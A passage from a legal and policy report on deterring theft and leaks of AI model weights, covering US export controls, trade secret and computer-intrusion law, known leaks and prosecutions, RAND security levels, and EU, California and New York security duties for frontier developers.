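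Legion would have faced a difficult procedural obstacle because Congress has largely exempted decisions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. Legion would therefore have needed to show that Commerce had acted outside its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, and courts are often reluctant to overrule the government on national security. Legion's argument about the meaning of "export" suited both constraints because it concerned the limits of the statute and did not require a judge to decide how dangerous the model was.

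No judge ruled on the order. Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Since Commerce can withdraw a letter within weeks, a future challenge could easily end the same way. HSF Kramer concludes that negotiation may get a company a faster and better result than litigation. This is sound advice for a developer losing revenue every day, but if developers follow it, Commerce may never have to defend its reading of the law in court.

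### Private letters as regulation

BIS has long used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and it sent some to Nvidia in 2025. The letters let BIS act on a danger that cannot wait for a new regulation, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that they often come before broader public restrictions. A typical letter names a product and a risky group of buyers, so the company can keep selling to everyone else. The June letter covered every foreign buyer of Anthropic's service, and Anthropic could not tell which buyers were foreign.

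At the July hearing, Kessler said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, and denied that a phone call had prompted it. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. When a Republican questioned the agency's priorities, Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

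Kessler also said the threat of another letter could influence other developers. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler said developers now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, on the same day that Commerce partly exempted Mythos 5. No second letter restricting an AI model appears to have become public by December 2026, but BIS does not publish these letters, so there may have been others.

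Without a published rule, a developer cannot work out in advance whether its weights need a licence. Under ECCN 4E091, it could count training operations and look up the security conditions for sending weights abroad. Anthropic had to learn in daily talks what would satisfy Commerce, and its competitors saw only part of the result. This process gives developers a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but no guidance on how well to protect their weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publicly define the dangerous capabilities and list models that have them under 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items. BIS could still act quickly, and every developer would face the same test.

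## Which legal regimes deter theft and leaks

Several laws threaten people who steal model weights with damages, fines or prison, but a large penalty does not deter someone who expects to escape it. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, modelled offenders as people who compare what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose. In its simplest form, the model predicts that a sanction deters when

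chance of paying × size of the sanction > gain

### A theft worth $500 million

Suppose a competitor expects to gain $500 million from a stolen model. A US court could award that gain as basic damages and add twice as much in exemplary damages, for a total of $1.5 billion. The competitor's expected payment would then exceed its gain only if its chance of having to pay were above one third. Without exemplary damages, even a competitor that was certain to pay would only give back its gain, so it would lose nothing by trying.

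A chance of one third is hard to reach because the developer has to discover the theft, trace it to the competitor, win in court and collect the money. If we give these steps invented chances of 70%, 80%, 60% and 90%, the chance of all four is only about 30%. The expected payment is then about $454 million, so the theft is still profitable. xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how a developer can fail in court even after identifying a suspect.

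A thief can also choose a use that is harder to detect. Selling public access to the model might bring in $500 million, but a 40% chance of having to pay damages is enough to deter it. Private use, for research or to train another model, might be worth only $200 million. With a 10% chance of paying three times that amount, the expected cost is $60 million, so the theft is profitable again. Damages may therefore discourage the most visible uses of stolen weights without preventing theft.

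Some thieves have little to gain from public sales anyway. Banerjee argues in an informal blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, that a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Banerjee makes an exception for a model that was not previously on sale and offers unusually good value. A large AI company with its own data centres would not have these disadvantages, but it would have more to lose in court.

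### How an injunction changes the calculation

An injunction stops a competitor's further gains. Suppose the competitor would gain $500 million at an even rate over two years, but a court stops it after six months, when it has made $125 million. The effect on deterrence depends on whether, and how, the injunction also changes the damages.

| What happens if the developer wins | Competitor's final position | Chance of paying needed to deter |
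|---|---|---|
| No injunction, damages of $1.5 billion | Loses $1 billion | 33% |
| Injunction after six months, damages still $1.5 billion | Loses $1.375 billion | 27% |
| Injunction after six months, damages of three times the gain so far | Loses $250 million | 67% |
| Injunction after six months, no damages | Keeps $125 million | No chance is high enough |

An early injunction can weaken deterrence if it also shrinks the award. The Second Circuit created this risk in *Syntel* when it refused to award avoided development costs to an owner that already had an injunction. The Seventh Circuit's approach in *Epic* largely avoids it. A developer should still ask for the injunction, because stopping a competitor's use of the model protects the developer's business whether or not the case deters future thieves. The competitor may also have spent heavily on products built around the model, and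 losing that investment would add to the sanction.

### Employees and foreign states

Damages deter individuals less than companies. An engineer with $2 million in savings has no more to fear from a $1.5 billion judgment than from one for $2 million. Prison is a more credible threat to the engineer, while damages matter more to a competitor that hires the engineer. Trade secret law can deter both parties because it allows for prison sentences as well as damages.

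Hackers working for a foreign state may face almost no chance of punishment. If that chance were one in a thousand, a sanction would have to exceed $500 billion to outweigh a gain of $500 million. The sanction would also have to fall on the government that benefits, not just on the hackers.

US authorities occasionally catch a foreign intelligence officer. Xu Yanjun, who worked for China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. Belgian police arrested him in 2018 after an American investigation drew him to Brussels, and a US judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Charges can also keep hackers from travelling to countries that might extradite them. These consequences are serious for individuals, but a government can assign the next theft to people who stay in their own country.

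### The regimes compared

The table applies the five questions from the start of this report to the departing employee, the foreign hackers and the public leak. The developer in all three cases is American. The first three rows give each regime's coverage, its effect after publication and its reach abroad. The other rows show whom the regime binds in each case and what remedy it provides.

| | US copyright | US trade secret law | EU database right | US export controls |
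|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers weights? | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if unpublished, but most transfers need no licence |
| Survives publication? | It would | No, once competitors can generally get the file | It would | Generally not; unclear after a leak |
| Reaches abroad? | Generally not | Yes, if the offender is American or someone acted in the US | Generally only acts in the EU | Yes |
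| Departing employee | Would bind the engineer and the competitor: injunction, losses and profits | Binds the engineer, and the competitor if it had reason to know: injunction, up to triple damages, prison | No claim, because the developer is not an EU maker | Bind people who send the weights to a recipient or use that needs a licence: fines, prison |
| Foreign hackers | Would cover the copying, but with little hope of enforcement | Covers the theft: up to 15 years in prison, if the US can arrest them | No claim | Cover a transfer to, for example, Chinese military intelligence: up to 20 years in prison, if the US can arrest them |
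| Public leak | Would bind US downloaders: takedown notices, damages | Binds the person who posted the file, but probably not people who download it after it has spread | No claim | Might bind the person who posted the file, but the developer gets no damages |

Trade secret law best deters departing employees and competitors, because US courts can reach both. Export controls carry a longer maximum sentence but do not apply to a theft that involves no export.

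Once a leak has spread, downloaders face little legal risk under any of the four regimes, because the two that would survive publication probably don't cover weights. The law might still deter the person who posts the file, if they expect the developer to find them.

### Computer-intrusion law

Computer-intrusion law punishes breaking into a computer, whatever the legal status of the files taken. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a US federal crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Prosecutors do not have to show that the information was secret, original or subject to export controls. If hackers broke into a developer's network and copied weights that had already leaked, a trade secret case would probably fail, but the hackers would still have committed a crime.

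The basic offence carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, or if the information was worth more than $5,000, and to ten years for some repeat offenders. A first offender therefore faces a shorter maximum sentence than for trade secret theft, but prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret or that the thief meant to injure the owner.

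Victims can also sue under the CFAA if their losses reach $5,000 within a year, but the statute defines loss narrowly. It covers the cost of investigating the break-in and restoring systems, and revenue lost because a service stopped working. A developer that spent $2 million on its response could claim that amount, but not the value of the weights. A $2 million award would do almost nothing to deter a thief who stood to gain $500 million.

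The CFAA fits the foreign hackers much better than the departing employee, because *Van Buren* excludes misuse of legitimate access from the statute. The employee would violate it by entering an off-limits part of the network, or by using a colleague's password after resigning. In a public leak, the person who posted the file may have broken into a computer to get it, but those who downloaded it from strangers did not.

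The act also protects foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications, so it covers a case that US trade secret law does not, in which foreign hackers steal an American developer's weights from a European data centre.

Other countries have similar offences. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access that breaches a security measure, except in minor cases, and to set a maximum sentence of at least two years. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 sets a maximum of two years for unauthorised access, or five if the offender intends to commit a further serious offence. In China, illegally obtaining data from computer systems carries a sentence of up to three years, or three to seven in especially serious cases.

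Arresting suspects remains the main difficulty. Many countries cooperate on computer crime through the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, but Russia and China have not joined it.

### Three leaks

In October 2022, someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and images. Its image model, which the company had made by fine-tuning the open-weight model Stable Diffusion on anime-style pictures, soon appeared on BitTorrent. NovelAI acknowledged the breach, but no lawsuit or prosecution appears to have followed.

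NovelAI's model stayed available and also spread in altered form. Users merged the leaked weights with those of other image models, often by averaging the files weight by weight. If a leaked network had weights of 3 and 4 and a public one had weights of 2 and 2, the blend would have weights of 2.5 and 3. A search for exact copies of the stolen file would miss such blends. Someone who downloaded a blend several steps later might have no idea that it contained stolen material, and it would be hard to show that they had reason to know.

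In February 2023, Meta began offering the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, a link to a leaked copy on BitTorrent appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta sent copyright takedown notices, including one to the code-hosting site GitHub over a program that downloaded the weights. The notices got some pages removed but had no effect on copies that people were already sharing with one another. In June, two US senators demanded an explanation from Meta.

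Meta does not appear to have sued anyone over the leak. It would have struggled to argue that the weights were still secret in a suit against later downloaders, and a suit against an unidentified researcher would have brought in little money. In July 2023 it released a better model, Llama 2, which most companies could download and use commercially for free, so it then had little commercial reason to pursue copies of the old one.

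The French company Mistral AI responded even more mildly in January 2024, when an unknown user posted a model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of an old model that Mistral had built by further training Llama 2. Mensch left a comment on the download page suggesting that the user might consider crediting Mistral, but he did not demand the file's removal, and copies stayed online.

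Mistral had a stronger legal position than Meta because it knew which customer the leak came from. Mensch said the file was watermarked, meaning it contained a hidden mark. A developer that gives each customer a differently marked copy can tell whose copy leaked. But suing an early customer over an outdated model might have cost Mistral more business than it could recover in damages.

In all three cases, the copies remained available and the person who leaked the weights appears to have escaped legal punishment. Leakers may still be possible to deter, because someone who posts a file for fun or admiration gains much less than a competitor that sells the model. If the leaker values the experience at $5,000 and would lose a job and savings worth $200,000 if punished, any chance of punishment above 2.5% outweighs the gain. Marked copies could plausibly provide that chance, as long as employees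 know about the marks and expect their employer or the developer to act.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who took material on the design of its AI chips and on the software that connects thousands of them into a supercomputer. The case did not involve model weights. A competitor could use this material to build a machine for training models, but not to run Google's existing ones.

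China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account. Meanwhile, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

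According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid Google's detection systems. Agents arrested him in March 2024, about 22 months after the first upload. A large model's weights would not fit into a note-taking app, so the same method would not work for them, but the delay shows how long an insider can go unnoticed.

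In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but upheld those for trade secret theft. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

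Prosecutors had some evidence of a link to the state. Ding had applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government, and wrote that he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. If an application like that is not enough, prosecutors will find it hard to prove economic espionage against other engineers who take secrets to Chinese start-ups. Economic espionage carries a longer sentence than trade-secret theft but is harder to prove, which reduces its deterrent value.

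The remaining theft counts against Ding carry up to 10 years each, but judges in comparable cases have imposed far less. Xiaolang Zhang, an Apple engineer who took secrets from the company's self-driving car project, received 120 days in prison. In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing.

Another engineer, Anthony Levandowski, downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving to found a company that Uber bought. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him before he had served any of it. Uber, however, gave Google's sister company Waymo shares worth about $245 million in a 2018 settlement. Waymo had learned of the problem partly because a supplier accidentally copied it on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board.

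### Sanctions without a trial

On 19 October 2026, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2023, which covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The five are Zhisuan, the investment company MiraclePlus and three of its associated funds and partnerships, according to China Money Network. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

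These sanctions avoid the hardest steps in a prosecution or lawsuit. The government does not have to arrest anyone or persuade a jury that the foreign company knew about the theft, so it can act against a beneficiary that never appears in an American court. It could impose the same sanctions on a Chinese company that received stolen weights. Trade secret theft is enough under the act, so the government could still use it after the espionage acquittal.

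The sanctions hurt targets more if they need American money. A start-up investor that raises funds internationally could suffer badly, and other investors may now check more carefully where founders got their technology. A ban on American investment does much less harm to an intelligence agency, or to a company with enough support from its own government.

### A breach that exposed weights

The closest thing to a confirmed theft of weights in 2025 or 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that trains and runs models for other businesses. Fireworks disclosed two breaches in October 2026. In the first, attackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, they broke into an outside cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

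Fireworks said on 9 November that the intrusions had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links this finding to the first breach. In *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 杨 (2026) lists unfinished model weights among the data the attackers accessed across both breaches and attributes the wider exposure to the second. Access does not quite prove that the attackers kept a usable copy, and an unfinished model may be worth little.

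The attackers probably wanted access they could resell rather than weights. Fireworks attributed the first breach to a criminal group seeking money, and 杨 describes the campaign as "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal credentials for AI services and sell the access to others, who use the models while the victim pays for the computing. According to Greig, Google's investigators found victims with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in one day, and total charges of up to $1 million. Someone who steals weights has to supply the chips to run them. Stolen access may therefore be more profitable for ordinary criminals, which would help explain why they have not targeted weights more often.

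Fireworks notified the police. Computer-intrusion law covers both breaches, whether or not the customers' unfinished weights qualify as trade secrets. The customers may still be able to bring trade-secret claims, because a thief who keeps a file private does not destroy its secrecy. But they first need to know who has the weights, and Fireworks has not identified the attackers behind the second breach.

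### Why so few cases are known

No leading developer appears to have confirmed the theft of the finished weights of one of its best closed models in 2025 or 2026. This does not show that the law deters theft, because developers may have good enough security or competitors may prefer distillation. Weights also lose much of their value within months, when better models appear.

Thefts may also have gone unnoticed, because a competent spy leaves the original file in place and runs the copy in private. A leak, by contrast, is public by definition. Companies that discover a theft may keep it quiet to protect an investigation or avoid alarming customers. If 20 thefts had taken place, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The absence of publicly known thefts therefore doesn't rule out a fair number of successful ones.

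The known cases are a poor sample in other ways. Leaks of older or smaller models are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to losing its most valuable one. Meta and Mistral also had business reasons to be lenient, since both were already publishing models for free. A company whose revenue depends on closed weights would probably sue anyone it could identify. It is also impossible to tell from these cases how often the law deterred theft, because nobody can count the people who considered stealing weights and decided against it.

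### Certainty and severity

In Becker's model, doubling the chance of punishment deters someone who is indifferent to risk as much as doubling the punishment does. Research on other offences suggests that the chance matters more in practice. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of studies and found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters people than that its severity does. The chance of getting caught was the important factor, and making long prison sentences even longer had little effect.

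However, in a laboratory experiment by the economist Lana Friesen (2012), larger fines improved compliance with a rule more than an equivalent increase in the odds of inspection, as would be expected of people who dislike risk. The participants knew the size of the fine and the exact odds, but an engineer thinking of taking a file can only guess the odds and may assume that nobody is watching.

Studies of music piracy are closer to the problem of leaked weights. In April 2009, Sweden made it easier for copyright owners to identify people who shared files illegally. *Piracy and Music Sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and found that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% over the next six months. The effect then almost disappeared, probably because the authorities rarely enforced the law. People seem to have pirated less only while they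 thought they might get caught.

American record companies tried to deter file sharing with mass lawsuits. *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee et al., 2006) tracked more than 2,000 file sharers and found that many shared less after the threats. Plenty of music remained available, though, because a few people can supply a song to everyone else. The same is true of leaked weights. A campaign that deterred 95% of 10,000 downloaders from sharing would still leave 500 copies in circulation.

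There is less evidence on trade secret theft itself, partly because victims often don't know it happened. The economist Ivan Png found in *Law and Innovation* (2017) that larger companies and those in high-technology industries spent more on research after US states strengthened their trade secret laws. This suggests the laws gave owners more confidence, but research spending does not show whether employees or competitors stole less.

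If the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity, a developer can do as much as a legislature to deter theft. In the $500 million example, the chance of discovering the theft was 70%. Better monitoring that raised it to 90% would increase the chance that the competitor pays from about 30% to 39%, and the expected payment from $454 million to $583 million, which is more than the competitor would gain. To reach the same expected payment without better monitoring, Congress would have to raise the maximum award from three times the gain to almost four. Nagin's evidence suggests that better monitoring would also be more likely than a higher award to deter a potential thief.

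## Legal duties to secure model weights

Trade secret law protects model weights only if the developer takes reasonable measures to keep them secret, so under that law a careless developer risks only losing its own claim. A public duty to secure weights applies even to a developer that doesn't value its right to sue, and a regulator can enforce it before a theft happens.

### Why reasonable measures can fall short

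Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $500 million and other people $4.5 billion, for example because criminals used the model to attack hospital computers. The table compares two security programmes with doing nothing, using invented figures.

| Security programme | Yearly cost | Chance of theft in a year | Cost plus expected loss to the developer | Cost plus expected loss to everyone |
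|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $50 million | $500 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 4% | $30 million | $210 million |
| Advanced | $70 million | 1% | $75 million | $120 million |

The developer does best with the basic programme, although the advanced one would be better for society. Economists call the harm to other people an externality because it does not appear in the accounts of the company that makes the decision.

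The reasonable-measures condition does little to close this gap. Courts consider what the secret is worth to its owner and how the owner might lose it, not the harm a thief could do to others. If a court would accept the basic programme as reasonable, the advanced one adds nothing to the developer's legal rights. The condition also gives developers little incentive where the right is worth little, as it is against foreign hackers. When an owner does forfeit its claim, the alleged thief benefits, so forfeiture is a poor way to protect the public.

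Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives competition, in addition to externalities, as a reason companies spend too little on security. A developer that pays for expensive security may fall behind rivals that do not. A legal duty on all developers removes much of this disadvantage, except against competitors in countries without one.

### RAND's five security levels

A legislature that wants to require more than reasonable measures has to specify how much security is enough. Most later proposals use the scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The RAND report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

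| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on personal devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few copies, on dedicated devices; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
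| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which protects weights while the model runs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

SL2 would not reliably stop the departing employee in the test cases, because SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders. Stopping the foreign hackers would take SL4, or SL5 if their government treated the theft as one of its few top priorities. RAND estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 addresses, but only a handful of the kind SL5 addresses.

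A strong defence at one point does not make up for a weak one elsewhere. If a developer encrypts its main copy of the weights but forgets a second copy on a test server, a thief will take the second copy. RAND therefore recommends independent layers of security, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought that SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted on cutting access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND says its lists are not a compliance standard, and these disagreements are a good reason for legislators not to copy the SL4 or SL5 list into a statute.

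### Work on SL5 and the laboratories' own plans

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is now trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 it published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that laboratories can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

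The draft would put the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would have a physical limit on the data that can leave it. At 1 megabit per second, for example, a thief would need about 17 months to remove a 5.6-terabyte file. The limit would also hinder developers that train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. The task force suggests carrying encrypted drives between sites but admits that this may not work.

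Current chips are another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and that commercial designs are not intended to resist physical attacks. Private companies may also be unable to vet their staff as thoroughly as a government can.

The draft's target date implies that no laboratory has reached SL5. Leading laboratories do not appear to publish their current RAND levels, so outsiders rely on their plans, many of which date from 2025. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI made no commitment to concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic announced a stricter standard in May 2025, meant to protect against criminal groups and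 most insiders but not the most sophisticated state attackers. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers' laptops still sometimes hold weights, a practice that would fail even SL2.

Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief contributed to the SL5 draft. Their involvement suggests that the companies take the problem seriously, but does not commit either company to meeting the standard.

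RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's earlier approach from weights to research methods. It identifies 44 ways to steal these methods and proposes five further levels for protecting them. Limiting outgoing data works well for a huge file of weights but does little to protect methods that an employee can pass on in a short conversation.

### Three laws with different demands

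The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law covering the security of advanced models. The table compares Article 55 of the EU's AI Act with *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text is in *Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
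| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the security duty applies only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same thresholds as California |
| Duty on weights | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Publish and follow a framework that describes how the company secures unreleased weights | The same, but the framework must go into detail |
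| Reporting | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Within 15 days, but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury | Within 72 hours, with the same condition for theft |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Start | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

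Only the EU law directly requires a developer to have security measures. The two state laws mainly require a developer to explain its security practices and then follow the practices it describes.

### The European Union

Article 55 applies to any company that offers a covered model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. The act does not define "adequate" cybersecurity, but its preamble mentions accidental leaks and model theft, and suggests securing weights, servers and datasets. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

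The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), on general-purpose AI (GPAI), gives more detail. The code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider may show in other ways that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

A company that signs the code must set a Security Goal, which names the attackers that its defences should stop. The goal must cover at least outside criminals and insiders, which is close to RAND's SL3. A March 2025 draft would have explicitly required SL3 or an equivalent. Under the final version, the company instead explains how far its measures align with standards or guidance such as RAND's report. An appendix lists specific measures, including encryption, tightly controlled software for using unreleased weights, and a register of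 every device that holds them. A company can substitute another measure if it justifies the change and the new measure achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to models less capable than certain open-weight models.

This flexibility lets providers adopt better methods without waiting for a new law. It also leaves the Commission to decide, case by case, whether a provider's goal was ambitious enough. After a state-sponsored theft, a provider that had planned only for criminals could argue that it had met its goal. The Commission could answer that the provider should have expected state hackers, given its model's capabilities.

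*The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach and a two-day deadline if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The code counts the removal of weights as a cybersecurity breach. However, the AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a provider might argue that it need not report a theft that has not yet caused such harm. A cautious provider would report it anyway, because it cannot know what the thief will do with the weights.

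### California

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that the state legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models against sophisticated attackers. SB 53 instead requires a large developer to publish a framework covering, among other topics, how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased model weights" should include those of a widely used chatbot, as long as the developer has not released the weights themselves.

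The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about following it. This encourages companies to keep their commitments, but also to commit to little. A developer that commits to SL4 and achieves only SL3 has broken the law, while one that commits to "industry-standard protections" and achieves SL2 may have complied. The requirement to publish partly offsets the incentive to make weak commitments, because customers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks.

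Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company has violated the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. A security engineer who discovers and reports that the company ignores its published rules on weights should qualify. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. These rules help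 only if someone inside the company notices the problem and is willing to report it.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act largely follows California's law but creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years, identify their main owners and share the office's costs. Operating without a current statement can cost $1,000 a day.

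The office can make rules, including additional reporting requirements, so it could strengthen the law without new legislation. For example, it could require companies to send it their frameworks or further information after an incident. It is less clear whether the office could set a minimum level of security for weights, because its power to add requirements concerns reporting and publication.

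The 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states also require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### A theft that hurts nobody yet

If foreign hackers copied a developer's weights and kept them in a private data centre, the developer would probably have to report the breach within five days if it had signed the EU code. In California and New York, the theft would not by itself be a reportable incident, because nobody would have died or been injured. State authorities might first learn of it months later, after someone used the model in an attack.

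New York legislators had considered a wider rule. The National Law Review describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that listed theft, inadvertent release and unauthorised access to weights among reportable incidents. The incident had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but no one had to be hurt. The final version spares developers from reporting some harmless intrusions, but it also deprives officials of a warning while they could still alert other laboratories or trace the file.

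The penalties differ even more. In the invented example, the advanced security programme left the developer $45 million a year worse off than the basic one, so a fine of $1 million or $3 million would not change its choice. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine is $600 million. The advanced programme would be worthwhile if the company otherwise had a more than 7.5% chance each year of paying that amount. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, and the Commission must first show that the company infringed the act intentionally or negligently.

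A published framework can also be evidence in a private lawsuit. If a developer sues a competitor for trade secret theft, the competitor can compare the framework with what the developer did. A developer that ignored its own rules would struggle to show that it took reasonable measures, and following a demanding framework would be strong support for its claim that it did. The state laws could therefore influence security more through the value of trade secrets than through their fines.

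### The repealed export rule's conditions

The repealed export rule's conditions for foreign data centres were the most specific US requirements for securing model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security required sites to have guarded buildings, dedicated devices and vetted staff, treat the weights as highly sensitive, record how people used them, and detect tampering with equipment.

On RAND's scale, the rule would fall roughly between SL3 and SL4. RAND lists dedicated devices and an insider-threat programme at SL3, and the federal cloud standard FedRAMP High at SL4. But the rule required neither confidential computing nor hardware enforcement of its limits on outgoing data, both of which RAND recommends at SL4.

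Neither state law requires anything like the rule's yearly outside assessment, although adding one would address much of the criticism of SB 53. A detailed list of requirements has drawbacks too. A ban on windows in server areas is easy to inspect, but a site can comply with it and still be vulnerable to a bribed administrator. An agency also has to keep revising the list as attackers change their methods.

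The security conditions had their own compliance date of 15 January 2026, eight months after the Commerce Department gave up enforcing the rule.

### Overseeing security without exposing it

Publishing all the details of a developer's defences would help thieves, so California and New York allow a developer to redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Details of how a company guards its weights are among the easiest to justify redacting, so the public will probably learn less about them than about any other part of the framework. The state does not automatically receive the full text under either statute, although New York's office could write a rule requiring developers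 to submit it.

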